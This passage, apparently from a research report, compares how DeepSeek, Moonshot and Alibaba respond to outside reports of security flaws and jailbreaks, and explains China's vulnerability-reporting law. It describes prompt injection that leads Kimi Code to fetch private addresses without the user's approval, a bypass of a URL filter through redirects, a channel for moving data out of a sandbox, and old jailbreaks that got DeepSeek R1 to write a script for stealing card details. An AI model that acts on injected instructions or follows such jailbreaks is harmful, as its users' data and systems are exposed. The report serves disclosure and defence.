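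Rehberger could not find a channel for security reports, so he used the "Contact Us" feature in the app. He and DeepSeek exchanged a few messages, and the company fixed the flaw a day later. So DeepSeek's silence towards Wiz was not a fixed policy of ignoring outsiders. The difference may be that people who handle an app's contact form expect to write back, whereas an employee who gets an alarming LinkedIn message from a stranger may just pass it to an engineer.

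This flaw also differed from the open database because it mainly threatened users and probably required a code change to fix. DeepSeek still acted within a day, which suggests that a quick repair did not depend on a danger to the company itself. Both cases involved a clear fault on a system that DeepSeek controlled.

N45HT's *Hacking AI with Markdown* describes a third case, in which DeepSeek's chat page turned specially written text into links that ran code when a user clicked them. N45HT says it reported the flaw and DeepSeek fixed it. The post is unsigned and undated, so it is weak evidence.

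Some other AI companies have a worse record of fixing flaws that Rehberger found. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* reviews the flaws in AI products that Rehberger published in 2025 and reports that vendors had left an alarming number unfixed. This doesn't show that DeepSeek is more responsive than those vendors. Many of the 2025 findings involve prompt injection in tools that can take actions on a user's behalf, and nobody has a complete cure for prompt injection. DeepSeek could repair its chat page without solving that problem, by stopping the page from running the code.

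GCVE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025) lists another case of cross-site scripting on DeepSeek's website, covering its models from R1 to V3.1, but marks it as disputed because some third parties say the behaviour is intended. The address begins with "run-html-chat", which suggests that DeepSeek set it up to run web pages that the chatbot writes for users. If so, code is supposed to run there, and to show that DeepSeek has something to fix, the finder would have to demonstrate that the code can reach something outside that page, such as a user's account.

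## Software flaws reported in Kimi and Qwen products

The flaws that outsiders reported to DeepSeek were all on its own servers and website. Moonshot AI also runs its Kimi chat service on its own servers, but it publishes the code of its programming tools on GitHub. Two flaws in that code have CVE numbers, and anyone can look up which version fixed each one. Outsiders have also described flaws in the chat service, but there is no public sign that Moonshot replied or fixed them.

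Comparing a single company's responses to different reports rules out some explanations for why the responses differ, such as the company's size or the country it works in. Other explanations remain, because the finders and the flaws were different each time, and different engineers may have read the reports.

### Two flaws in Kimi's published code

CVE-2026-25046 is a flaw in the Kimi Agent SDK, a set of code libraries for building Kimi's coding assistant into other programs. Moonshot's developers used two scripts to publish an extension for the code editor VS Code. These scripts passed file names straight to the command line, so a file with a command hidden in its name could make the developer's computer run that command. The flaw could not harm ordinary users, who never receive the scripts. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-25046* (2026), a copy of the catalog record kept by Luxembourg's computer incident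 response center, gives it a severity score of 2.9 out of 10. The finder uses the name Hackerman70000, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-5361* (2026).

Moonshot's GitHub project has its own advisory on this flaw, which the catalog record cites as confirmation. GitHub reserved the CVE number on 28 January 2026 and published the record about 31 hours later. GitHub normally assigns a number when a project's maintainers ask for one, so somebody at Moonshot had probably accepted the finding by then. Moonshot fixed the scripts in version 0.1.6. The catalog record does not include the date of Hackerman70000's report, so the number of days from report to fix is unknown.

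CVE-2026-17534 was more serious because it affected users of Kimi Code, the coding assistant itself. Kimi Code has a tool that fetches web pages for the model. Moonshot had tried to keep this tool away from private addresses, such as services running on the user's own computer, by refusing any address on a fixed list. According to JFrog's *Kimi Code is vulnerable to a FetchURL SSRF Protection Bypass* (2026), the check covered only the address as written, so an attacker could get past it with a public address that led to a private machine or a public page that redirected to one. This kind of flaw is called server-side request forgery because the attacker makes someone else's program send requests to places the attacker cannot reach directly.

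An attacker could exploit the flaw through prompt injection, for example in a document that Kimi Code reads. Kimi Code would then fetch the address without asking the user, because Moonshot had included the tool among the actions that need no approval. JFrog, a software-security company, rated the flaw medium severity, with a score of 5.5.

Natan Nehorai, a researcher at JFrog, found the flaw in Kimi Code. Moonshot fixed it in version 0.27.0, released on 17 July 2026 according to Kimi's *Changelog* (2026), and JFrog published its advisory ten days later. Kimi Code now checks where an address actually leads and checks again after every redirect.

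JFrog does not describe any contact with Moonshot or say when it reported the flaw. It probably did warn the company, because it published after the fix, as in coordinated disclosure, and links to the exact change in Moonshot's code. The finished fix can't have waited long for a release, since Moonshot put out 15 versions of Kimi Code between 6 and 20 July.

Moonshot gave the less serious flaw more prominent notice. It has a GitHub advisory for the scripts, which put no user at risk, but JFrog links to no Moonshot advisory for the more serious flaw in the fetching tool. The Kimi Code changelog mentions that flaw in one line, the second of ten bug fixes listed for the version that fixed it. The line describes the fix accurately but does not include a CVE number or credit JFrog.

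Moonshot could not have included the CVE number in its changelog entry on 17 July, because JFrog reserved the number only on 27 July, the day it published its findings, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-17534* (2026). A prominent warning would also have alerted attackers before most users had upgraded. That reason for a quiet notice became much weaker once JFrog published the details, but the entry still has neither the number nor the credit.

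The changelog lists other security fixes. Version 0.25.0, released on 16 July, fixed a flaw in Kimi Code's web server that let people use all its functions without the required access token. In September, version 2.1.0 tightened several protections, including one that stops the assistant from following links to files outside the user's project. Version 2.1.1, released the next day, rolled back "some of the overly defensive changes". The changelog does not identify these changes, so users can't tell whether they included any of the security protections.

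None of these entries credits an outsider or has a CVE number. Moonshot's staff may have found all of these flaws, or outsiders may have reported some. The changelog is good evidence that Moonshot fixes security flaws in Kimi Code and tells users about them, but weak evidence of how it treats the people who report them.

### The Kimi chat sandbox

The Kimi chat service can run code for its users in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the code away from the rest of Moonshot's systems. In *Kimi Sandbox* (2026), a researcher using the name elvec1o lists 15 findings about this environment and reports exploiting nine of them.

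The two most important findings were that programs in the sandbox could send data to an outside server through a channel Moonshot had not filtered, and that any program there could read the other programs' settings, including passwords. A secret that Moonshot placed in a user's session could therefore have leaked without the user noticing.

The researcher also found that much of the isolation worked. Attempts to break out of the sandbox failed, and the tests that succeeded affected only the researcher's own session. The leaked passwords were placeholders, and the leaked Google key comes with a public version of the Chromium browser. The tests therefore showed that data could leave the sandbox, but not that anyone could obtain another user's data or valuable Moonshot secrets.

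This may have affected how Moonshot received the report. The researcher's first message offered the leaked Google key as proof. An engineer who recognised the key might have thought the sender had mistaken a public value for a secret, and not read the later messages carefully.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 29 April | The researcher first contacts Moonshot |
| Friday 1 May | The researcher sends full technical details; China's Labour Day holiday begins |
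| Tuesday 5 May | The holiday ends |
| Thursday 7 May | The researcher follows up again; date given for the published tests |
| Saturday 9 May | The researcher publishes |

The researcher reports that Moonshot never responded. This is one person's account, and Moonshot has not publicly given its own. The timeline names the recipient as the "Kimi security team" but gives no address, so it is unclear whether the messages went to a monitored mailbox. *Kimi Sandbox* does not include the messages.

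Ten days is short by the usual standards of coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC, a US center at Carnegie Mellon University that passes vulnerability reports to vendors, normally allows 45 days before it publishes, and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. Moonshot received the technical details on the first day of a public holiday, which left its staff three working days before publication. If the test date in the table is right, some of the published results were only two days old, and Moonshot may have had no chance to see them.

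Tencent and Alibaba both promise to acknowledge reports within two working days. Moonshot had four full working days to do so after the first message. If that message reached the right people, Moonshot was slow to acknowledge the report by its competitors' own standards, though it was not slow to fix the flaws by any common standard.

The researcher also went further than Wiz did with DeepSeek's database, leaving a program running in the sandbox that sent data out every hour. They then published working instructions without any sign that Moonshot had fixed the problem. These choices made the findings easier to verify, but a security team might reasonably have treated the researcher as an attacker.

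There is no public record of what Moonshot did after 9 May. Its changelog covers only Kimi Code, so a repair to the chat sandbox would not appear there, and Moonshot could have fixed the unfiltered channel without announcing it. Anyone with a Kimi account could check by repeating the tests, but no one is known to have published a repeat.

### A script flaw in Kimi's preview

The Kimi chat service can also preview web pages that the model has written. *CVE-2026-39107 Detail* (2026), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes how the site inserted the model's code directly into its own page. Malicious code in the model's answer would then run in the browser session of any user who opened the preview. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-39107* (2026) rates the flaw 6.3, in the medium range, and names MGTx2 as the publisher of a write-up.

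Some of this behaviour may be intended, as with the disputed entry about DeepSeek's website, since a preview has to run code to be useful. The usual safe design runs that code in a separate frame that cannot access the user's account. If Kimi's preview inserted the code into the main page, as NVD's description implies, that was a flaw. Moonshot has not publicly confirmed or disputed this.

There is no sign that Moonshot fixed the flaw either. In June, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-39107* (2026) listed no repair or advisory, and its only references were MGTx2's own GitHub pages. But there is no public evidence that MGTx2 wrote to Moonshot. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39107* (2026), MITRE, the American nonprofit that runs the CVE catalog, reserved the number on 6 April 2026 and published the record on 3 June. A finder can get a number from MITRE without contacting the company, so Moonshot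 may not have known about the flaw during those 58 days.

Moonshot may not have noticed the record afterwards either. The vendor and product fields contain only "n/a", so searching the catalog for Moonshot's products by those fields will miss it. The description gives the version as "Kimi AI v1.0", which does not help users much because there is no numbered release they could install to be safe.

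### Why published code leaves a record

GitHub lets the owners of a project switch on a private form for reporting vulnerabilities. When a finder submits the form, GitHub creates a draft advisory that only the finder and the project's maintainers can see, where they discuss the flaw and prepare a fix. The maintainers can then ask GitHub for a CVE number and publish the advisory, which lists the affected versions, the fixed version and the finder's name.

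Other databases copy the record, often within days. The Chinese vulnerability site 神龙 has an entry for the Kimi Agent SDK flaw, *CVE-2026-25046*, that includes text from CNNVD, one of China's national vulnerability databases. Moonshot published its advisory for the flaw through GitHub, but it is unclear whether it has switched on GitHub's private reporting form for all its projects.

Even if a developer publishes no advisory, anyone can compare two versions of the code and see what changed. JFrog could therefore link to the change that fixed Kimi Code and give the version number, so users can check whether their copy includes the fix.

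Developers also have a practical reason to announce repairs to software that people install, because they need to persuade users to upgrade. Users would not have to do anything after a repair to the chat sandbox, and announcing it would mainly embarrass Moonshot. Moonshot's public record would therefore look different for the two kinds of software even if it handled every report the same way.

This can't explain why the sandbox researcher got no private reply. But there is no public evidence that JFrog or Hackerman70000 got a written reply either, and they had less reason to mention not getting one because Moonshot fixed the flaws they found. The finder's identity may also matter, since an email from an established company like JFrog may get more attention than one sent under a pseudonym.

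### Alibaba's Qwen software

Alibaba's coding assistant, Qwen Code, also has public code. It runs commands on the user's computer and normally asks for approval first, except for commands that only read information. The security company Aikido (2026) listed a flaw in this exception on 3 February. Qwen Code treated two text-processing commands as read-only although they can also change files and start other programs. Alibaba fixed this in version 0.8.0. A week later Aikido listed another flaw, in which Qwen Code checked only the first line of a multi-line command. Alibaba fixed that in 0.9.0.

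Neither flaw had a CVE number when Aikido listed it, and Aikido names no outside reporter. It says it found both before public disclosure. Aikido may have reported them to Alibaba, or it may have noticed the fixes in the published code after Alibaba's own developers made them. The listings therefore show that Alibaba fixed the flaws, but not that an outside report prompted the fixes.

Vulnerability databases can also be incomplete. The entry *@qwen-code/qwen-code* in the security company Snyk's database covers 409 versions of Qwen Code and lists no direct vulnerabilities in the package, so someone who checked only Snyk could wrongly conclude that Qwen Code had never had a flaw of its own.

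The record is worse for Qwen-Agent, Alibaba's toolkit for building programs in which a Qwen model reads documents and uses tools. VulnCheck's *Qwen-Agent Server-Side Request Forgery via Caller-Supplied Document URL* credits George Chen with finding a severe flaw in versions up to 0.0.34. The toolkit's document reader fetches whatever is at any address it is given, including pages on the server's private network. The web interface requires no login, so anyone who can reach it can exploit the flaw. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-82275* (2026), from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, describes a related flaw that lets a visitor read any file the server program can read.

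IONIX's *CVE-2026-82268* (2026) reported no fixed release for Chen's flaw as of 28 August, the day the related flaw became public. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-82268* still linked to no patch in late November. Sites like these update some fields automatically and may miss a new release, so Alibaba could have fixed the flaw without these pages showing it. But a fix to public code is easy to find and link to, and three months was enough time for someone to do so.

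The report was probably public from the start, since OffSeq links to a numbered issue, or public problem report, in Qwen-Agent's GitHub project. An issue like this alerts attackers at the same time as the developers. It may also bypass Alibaba's response center, where the company wants such reports sent. It is unclear whether anybody reported the flaw there, or whether Qwen-Agent's developers answered the issue. They might argue that the web interface is only a demonstration for use on one's own computer, and so may not see a missing login as a flaw.

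Tencent had the same type of flaw in WeKnora, its open-source tool for answering questions about a collection of documents. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-30858*, Tencent fixed it in version 0.3.0, and Tencent's GitHub project has an advisory about it. Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent each had a program that fetched addresses without properly checking where they led. Moonshot and Tencent have published fixes, but there is no known fix from Alibaba.

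Alibaba's general attitude to security is unlikely to explain its handling of Qwen-Agent, since it fixed Qwen Code and has long rewarded outside reports. Qwen-Agent may get less attention. It had only reached version 0.0.34, while Alibaba had released hundreds of versions of Qwen Code. Even a company with a well-organised response center can leave a report about a neglected project unanswered, especially if the finder posts it where the center's staff don't look.

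## Chinese law on software vulnerabilities

Chinese law requires companies to accept reports of software flaws, fix them and, in many cases, tell the government about them. It does not require companies to answer the person who sent the report. Moonshot could therefore have obeyed all of these rules and still not replied to the researcher who tested its sandbox.

The main rules are the Vulnerability Regulations, which three government bodies issued on 12 July 2021 and which took effect on 1 September. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) receives vulnerability reports. The other two are the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), still lists the regulations among the rules that companies must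 follow.

### Who has to do what

*Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reprints all 16 articles in machine translation. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, lists the same duties.

| Article | Duty | Who must comply |
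|---|---|---|
| 5 | Keep a channel open for vulnerability reports, with records for at least six months | Product providers, network operators, sites that collect reports |
| 7 | Check a flaw at once and assess the harm it could do | Product providers |
| 7 | Report it to the industry ministry within two days | Product providers |
| 7 | Repair it promptly, and warn users if they need to act | Product providers |
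| 8 | Check flaws in their own systems at once and repair them promptly | Network operators |
| 9 | Publish nothing about a flaw before the provider offers a fix, unless the authorities agree | Anyone who finds, collects or publishes flaws |
| 9 | Publish no details of flaws in the systems that network operators use | Anyone who finds, collects or publishes flaws |
| 9 | Give unpublished flaws to nobody overseas except the product's provider | Anyone who finds, collects or publishes flaws |

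A product provider supplies hardware or software. A network operator runs an information system, and owning a company website is enough to qualify, according to the law firm Linklaters' *US-China Tech* (2022). A company can be both. Moonshot, for example, is a product provider when it publishes Kimi Code and a network operator when it runs the Kimi chat service. Only product providers have to report vulnerabilities to the ministry within two days.

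The two-day report to the government is also the only step with a fixed deadline. In 2019 the industry ministry proposed repair deadlines of 90 days for a product and 10 days for a service or system, according to the translation in DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019). The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2019) objected that companies would have to fix flaws in the order they arrived instead of starting with the most dangerous. Whatever the reason, the final version requires only "timely" repair.

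Companies have no duty to reply to people who report flaws, so there is no deadline for replying. Article 7 encourages companies to reward these people but does not require it.

### A flaw found in China

Suppose a researcher in Shanghai finds that a coding assistant made by a Hangzhou company lets a malicious web page run commands on the user's computer. People install the assistant on their own machines, so the company is a product provider.

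The regulations encourage researchers to report a flaw to the company and to the state's vulnerability databases, but do not require either report. They forbid researchers to publish the flaw before a fix exists or to send it to a foreign body such as CERT/CC. Read literally, the ban on telling foreign bodies could cover some ordinary ways of reporting, because Alibaba runs its bounty on HackerOne and Moonshot publishes its code on GitHub, and American companies own both sites. The regulations do not make clear whether reporting through such a site counts as telling the company or an overseas organisation.

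Once the company learns of the flaw, it must investigate immediately. Within two days it must send the ministry the product's name, model and version, and describe the flaw's technical features, the harm it could do and how far that harm could spread. It is unclear whether the two days start when the researcher's email arrives or when an engineer confirms that the flaw is real. The ministry passes the report on to a police information center and to CNCERT, China's national emergency response team for computer security.

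The ministry, the police and CNCERT may all have the details within about two days. Users usually learn of the flaw later, when the company has an update for them to install. The researcher can then publish too, but must include the fix or a way to limit the harm, and must not exaggerate the danger or include tools for exploiting the flaw. During major national events, the researcher also needs the consent of the Ministry of Public Security to publish.

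If the company never fixes the flaw, the researcher can't simply publish after 45 or 90 days, as many researchers elsewhere do. They have to discuss early publication with the company and report to both ministries, which assess the matter and publish it themselves. Ignoring a report from a Chinese researcher therefore carries less risk of embarrassment for a company than ignoring one from abroad.

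### The same flaw found abroad

The company's duties are the same if a researcher in Berlin finds the flaw and reports it privately. The company must still tell the ministry within two days, so if it obeys the law, the researcher's warning will reach the Chinese government.

A researcher outside China has much more freedom. Linklaters concludes that the regulations do not seem to reach organisations registered abroad. The researcher can involve CERT/CC, ask MITRE for a CVE number, set a deadline and publish when it runs out, whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. The public may therefore learn of the flaw weeks or months earlier than if the researcher were in Shanghai.

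Article 77 of the Cybersecurity Law, the statute behind the regulations, allows the authorities to freeze the assets of people overseas who seriously harm China's cybersecurity. The wording is broad, but the authorities are unlikely to use it against someone who reports a flaw and waits for a fix.

According to Linklaters, US law has also required American companies since May 2022 to get a licence before sending a vulnerability notice to a Chinese business partner that the Chinese government partly owns or operates. The Chinese partner may have to report a flaw within two days of learning about it, while the American company is still waiting for a licence to disclose it. An American finder who does not report a flaw may therefore be worried about a US regulator.

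### Flaws on a company's own servers

Article 8 applies to an exposed database like DeepSeek's because it is a fault in a system the company operates. The company must repair the fault promptly, but Article 8 does not require it to report to the ministry, tell the public or thank the finder.

Article 9 is stricter about servers than about installed software. It forbids finders to publish details of flaws in operators' systems, even after the operator has fixed them. Wiz published the addresses and ports of DeepSeek's exposed database on the day DeepSeek secured it. A Chinese security firm that did the same could have broken the law. Chinese researchers may have found and reported many such flaws that they were never allowed to describe publicly, and this alone could make the foreign share of reports look larger than it is.

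Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law applies to providers of network services as well as products. Providers that discover "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" must act immediately, and must inform users and the authorities "in accordance with regulations". These quotations come from *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, which includes the amendments in force since 1 January 2026. The 2021 regulations supply the details for products but not for services, although the 2019 draft would have covered services and systems.

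Article 44 of the Cybersecurity Law separately requires a company to inform users and the authorities if personal information has leaked or may have leaked. This would probably cover a database of private conversations that anyone could open, if the conversations identified people. DeepSeek is not known to have told its users about the exposure. It may have considered the rule inapplicable, or it may not have followed it.

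A flaw is also different from an incident, in which something has already gone wrong, such as an intrusion or a large data leak. Article 27 requires network operators to start their emergency plans when an incident occurs and to report it to the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration's measures on incident reporting, in force since 1 November 2025, give most operators at most four hours to report incidents above a set level of severity. A researcher who warns of a flaw that is not known to have been exploited has not reported an incident, but the company may find one when it examines its logs.

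### Fines for companies and for researchers

A product provider that refuses to fix or report a flaw, or whose failure to do so causes harm, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (up to about $74,000), which is a minor cost for a large company. The amended law adds fines of up to 2 million yuan for a large-scale data leak and up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for damage as severe as a critical system losing its main functions.

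The amendments, adopted in October 2025, raised the ordinary fines for improper publication much more sharply. In 2021, Duan and Xie reported a maximum fine of 100,000 yuan for organisations and people who improperly published flaws. The maximum is now 1 million yuan in serious cases or when the publisher refuses to correct the violation, and the authorities can also close the website. On paper, a Chinese security firm that publishes too early can therefore face a larger ordinary fine than a company that refuses to repair its product.

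Public examples of enforcement are scarce. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the Cyberspace Administration's Qingdao office penalised a technology company for violations that included failing to repair vulnerabilities promptly. The newsletter does not name the company or give the size of the penalty. It also describes draft rules that would let police scan companies' networks for vulnerabilities, so they could find neglected flaws without waiting for a report.

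In the best-known penalty, the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because it had not promptly reported a severe software flaw to the ministry. Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at the company, found the flaw in November 2021 in Log4j, a free logging program that millions of systems used. On 24 November Chen reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. Scott and colleagues say this followed good international practice or came close to it.

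The legal basis for the suspension is uncertain. Alibaba did not make Log4j, and the regulations only encourage people to tell the ministry about flaws they find in someone else's product. Scott and colleagues cite a source who thought the ministry had relied on a clause in its partnership contract with Alibaba. In *Sleight of hand*, a later Atlantic Council study, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) infer that researchers must also report flaws in other companies' code. The wording of the regulations does not go that far, but after the suspension a cautious Chinese company might well act as if it did.

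### The state's vulnerability databases

Several official databases collect flaws, and they have confusingly similar names.

| Database | Who runs it | What happens to a report |
|---|---|---|
| NVDB | Industry ministry | Receives the two-day reports; does not publish them |
| CNVD | CNCERT | Receives flaws from the NVDB and from volunteers; publishes some |
| CNNVD | Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service | Receives flaws from partner companies; publishes entries based on public information |
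| CAIVD | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), under the industry ministry | Collects and checks flaws in AI products |

The NVDB began operating on the day the regulations took effect, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The South China Morning Post reported that the ministry launched four websites that day, covering flaws in networks, mobile apps, industrial control systems and smart cars. Cary and Del Rosso found in 2023 that only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number could use the NVDB, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time. A foreign researcher therefore has no practical way to check whether a company passed on a report.

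The database for AI, the CAIVD, is much newer. CAICT launched it on 12 December 2025 under the ministry's guidance, according to Zhitong Caijing (2025), a Chinese financial news service. CAICT plans to collect and verify security vulnerabilities in AI products and urge providers to fix them promptly. An outsider ignored by a company could therefore try CAICT, though it may have no power to order repairs.

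The CNNVD issued a bulletin on 2 April 2026 about a surge in AI-related vulnerabilities over ten days in late March, according to Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026). Trivium, a research firm, links the official concern to flaws in OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act on a user's computer. OpenClaw is ordinary software built around a model, so the bulletin is not evidence that officials treat a model's bad answers as vulnerabilities.

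### Whether a chatbot or a set of weights is a "network product"

The regulations define a network product only as "hardware and software". Linklaters, drawing on the Cybersecurity Law and national standards, defines it more fully as hardware, software or systems that collect, store, transmit, exchange or process information as part of a network, and includes application software among its examples. A chatbot's mobile app and a coding assistant both easily fit this description.

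The chat service behind the app is harder to classify. A user who opens a chatbot in a browser receives a service and installs nothing, which suggests that the developer is acting as a network operator. But the developer may use the same server code to answer requests from its app, and one could argue that the app and the server form a single product. If regulators accepted that argument, the developer would have to report a server flaw to the ministry within two days. Otherwise, it would still have to repair the flaw under Article 8.

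In June 2026 the CNNVD, a state database, listed the script flaw in Kimi's chat preview, as Vulners' *Moonshot AI Kimi AI 安全漏洞* (2026) records. The CNNVD therefore treats a flaw in a hosted chatbot as a security vulnerability. The listing is weak evidence about Moonshot's legal duties, because the CNNVD copies public catalogs. Cary and Del Rosso could trace every CNNVD entry to information that was already public, and the Kimi entry has the same date as the CVE record.

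Open weights are the least clear case. A weights file is a long list of numbers that does nothing until a program loads it, so a lawyer could argue that the program is the software and the weights are only data. Another lawyer could argue that the weights determine how the whole system processes information, so a developer who publishes them is supplying the system's most important part. The launch of the CAIVD supports treating AI products in general as network products, but the announcement does not mention weights. Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, a new article on AI, does not settle the matter either. It commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, but gives model developers no specific duties.

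If weights were classified as a network product, DeepSeek would have to repair their flaws and help users install the repair, but it cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Makers of ordinary free software have the same difficulty, which the law addresses by requiring them to notify users who may be affected. For weights, that could mean a notice on the download page.

### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

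The Vulnerability Regulations do not define "vulnerability". The nearest official wording is the Cybersecurity Law's definition of cybersecurity, which covers keeping networks stable and reliable, preventing attacks and "illegal use", and protecting the integrity, secrecy and availability of data. A typical jailbreak does not expose anyone's data or disrupt the service, but using one to get instructions for a bomb may be illegal use, so the definition does not clearly exclude jailbreaks.

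Article 24 provides a better argument for including jailbreaks because it covers "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks". Even if a jailbreak is not a vulnerability, a model that reliably helps people make weapons could be a security defect or another risk in a network service. The company would then have to act on it, inform users and report it "in accordance with regulations", although no regulation on vulnerabilities explains how to report a jailbreak.

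CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on governing AI safety, says that traditional management mechanisms adapt poorly to AI and that AI security is harder to test and evaluate than network or data security. CAICT had launched its AI database a month earlier. If CAICT itself thinks the old mechanisms fit AI poorly, companies can hardly be certain that the old reporting duties apply to a model's answers.

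Experts outside China have the same debate about the CVE catalog. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts, poisoned training data and data leakage in models look like vulnerabilities but do not fit the CVE definition. It proposes assigning CVE numbers to the software around a model instead. NVIDIA publishes models itself, so it has an interest in the answer. The CVE definition has no force in Chinese law, but Tencent makes much the same distinction in its rules for reports about Yuanbao.

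Tencent's public refusal to accept jailbreak reports is also indirect evidence about the law. Article 5 requires companies to keep a channel open for vulnerability reports, and a company of Tencent's size would be taking a risk by publicly refusing jailbreak reports if its lawyers thought the article covered them. Its lawyers may have concluded that it doesn't, or they may expect that nobody will enforce it.

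The regulations would be very hard to apply if every jailbreak counted as a vulnerability. Developers would have to notify the ministry within two days of each new jailbreak that users discovered. Researchers in China could not show a jailbreak to a foreign colleague, or publish it before the developer had fixed it, and old open weights may never be completely fixed. No regulator is known to have applied the regulations this way. In practice, the law on vulnerabilities probably covers the servers and software around a model, while China's content rules cover the model's answers.

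### Whether the law speeds up repairs

On this reading, the law gives a company clear reasons to repair an open database or a flawed program, but much weaker reasons to repair a jailbreak. The cases are consistent with this. DeepSeek closed its database quickly and Moonshot repaired Kimi Code, but the old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

But companies everywhere close exposed databases, because leaving them open endangers the company. DeepSeek also appears to have neglected the law's easiest duty, which is to keep a channel for receiving vulnerability reports. In January 2025, more than three years after Article 5 took effect, Wiz could not find one. DeepSeek might have argued that the contact form in its app was enough, and no regulator is known to have objected. Alibaba, by contrast, was rewarding outside researchers by 2015, years before the rule existed. The law therefore does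 not explain well which companies prepare to receive reports.

The law may have more effect on companies with weak security teams. Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry's database for mobile apps has a team that helps companies repair flaws, though they could not establish when it steps in. They also see a possible benefit for other companies. If security firms can read reports in the NVDB, they can learn to detect attacks on a flaw before the software's maker has a fix. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the firms have this access.

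### What the state can do with an early report

Critics abroad worry that the government will use unrepaired flaws to attack people. Cary and Del Rosso traced reports from the industry ministry to CNCERT, which shares data with technical partners, including the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security and a military contractor linked to the hack of Anthem, an American health insurer. The police also receive the reports and hack targets inside China, so flaws in a Chinese chatbot could help them watch its users.

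This shows that intelligence services could get the reports, but not that they have used a flaw reported under the 2021 rules in an attack. Stronger evidence comes from earlier, voluntary reporting. Moriuchi and Ladd (2017), in *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, compared the CNNVD with its American counterpart. According to Cary and Del Rosso's summary, the ministry probably passed serious flaws to its hackers and delayed publishing them. After studying leaked records, Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council called the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for a Chinese ministry (Insurance Journal, 2025).

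Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more flaws that software makers did not yet know about, and called the new regulations a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

China's Foreign Ministry told Insurance Journal that the rules "aim to prevent the leakage and unauthorized disclosure of vulnerable information". It also said that they support reporting flaws directly to a product's provider, including a foreign one. This is correct, so the regulations did not forbid Chen's message to Apache. The Cybersecurity Law allows the authorities to use information from their cybersecurity work only to safeguard cybersecurity, and it provides for disciplinary action against officials responsible for misuse. Outsiders cannot check whether agencies respect this limit, and an intelligence service might consider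 its own hacking a way of safeguarding cybersecurity.

For a researcher abroad, the danger depends on where the flaw is. Early knowledge of a flaw in Kimi Code, which users have to update themselves, would be more useful to a hacker than early knowledge of an open database. Publishing without warning the Chinese company, as some researchers may prefer to do, would reveal the flaw to every other attacker as well.

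### Why companies may prefer to say nothing

When a company receives a report of a flaw, Chinese law directs its attention to officials, who can fine it, and to users who need an update. A company that publishes an account of a late repair may be providing evidence against itself. Replying only to the person who reported the flaw is less risky, but the regulations give the company no credit for it.

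The effect on what the public learns is visible in one official database. Cary and Del Rosso found that CNCERT's collection of flaws in industrial control systems grew by a few hundred entries a year from 2018 to 2020, but by only ten in 2022. They think CNCERT may be waiting for fixes before it publishes, and that the systems' makers may not be receiving the reports at all. Scott and colleagues looked for a similar drop in the flaws that Chinese researchers reported to foreign makers such as Microsoft. The drop was smaller and less consistent than they had expected, and US sanctions on Chinese companies may explain part of it. Neither study measured how often Chinese companies reply to people who report flaws.

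Chinese law does not stop developers from replying to people who report flaws. With the Vulnerability Regulations in force, DeepSeek exchanged messages with Johann Rehberger about a flaw in its chat page before fixing it, and Moonshot published a GitHub advisory for the flaw that Hackerman70000 found.

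## Jailbreak reports to DeepSeek and Alibaba

Chinese law on vulnerabilities probably does not cover jailbreaks, so DeepSeek and Alibaba can mostly decide for themselves how to respond to reports of them. Old jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek's models in January 2025 and again in May 2026. These results don't show whether DeepSeek ignores reports, because most of the testers do not say that they sent it any. Two accounts do describe a report. In one, the finder says DeepSeek fixed the problem, and in the other, DeepSeek replied in writing.

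### The first tests of R1

Within a week of R1's release on 20 January 2025, the threat-intelligence firm KELA had jailbroken it with methods about two years old. KELA notes in *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025) that OpenAI had blocked one of these methods in GPT-4, at least in its original wording. The same method got R1 to write a script for stealing credit card details. KELA also argues that R1 is easier to attack because it shows users its reasoning. DeepSeek displayed the reasoning on purpose, so it might have rejected that part of the finding.

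KELA does not mention contacting DeepSeek. The old jailbreaks were publicly available online, so DeepSeek could have tested them before release. The result is good evidence that DeepSeek prepared poorly, but it is not evidence of how the company responds to outside reports. The same is true of a finding by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which got three other known jailbreak methods to work on DeepSeek that week, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks*.

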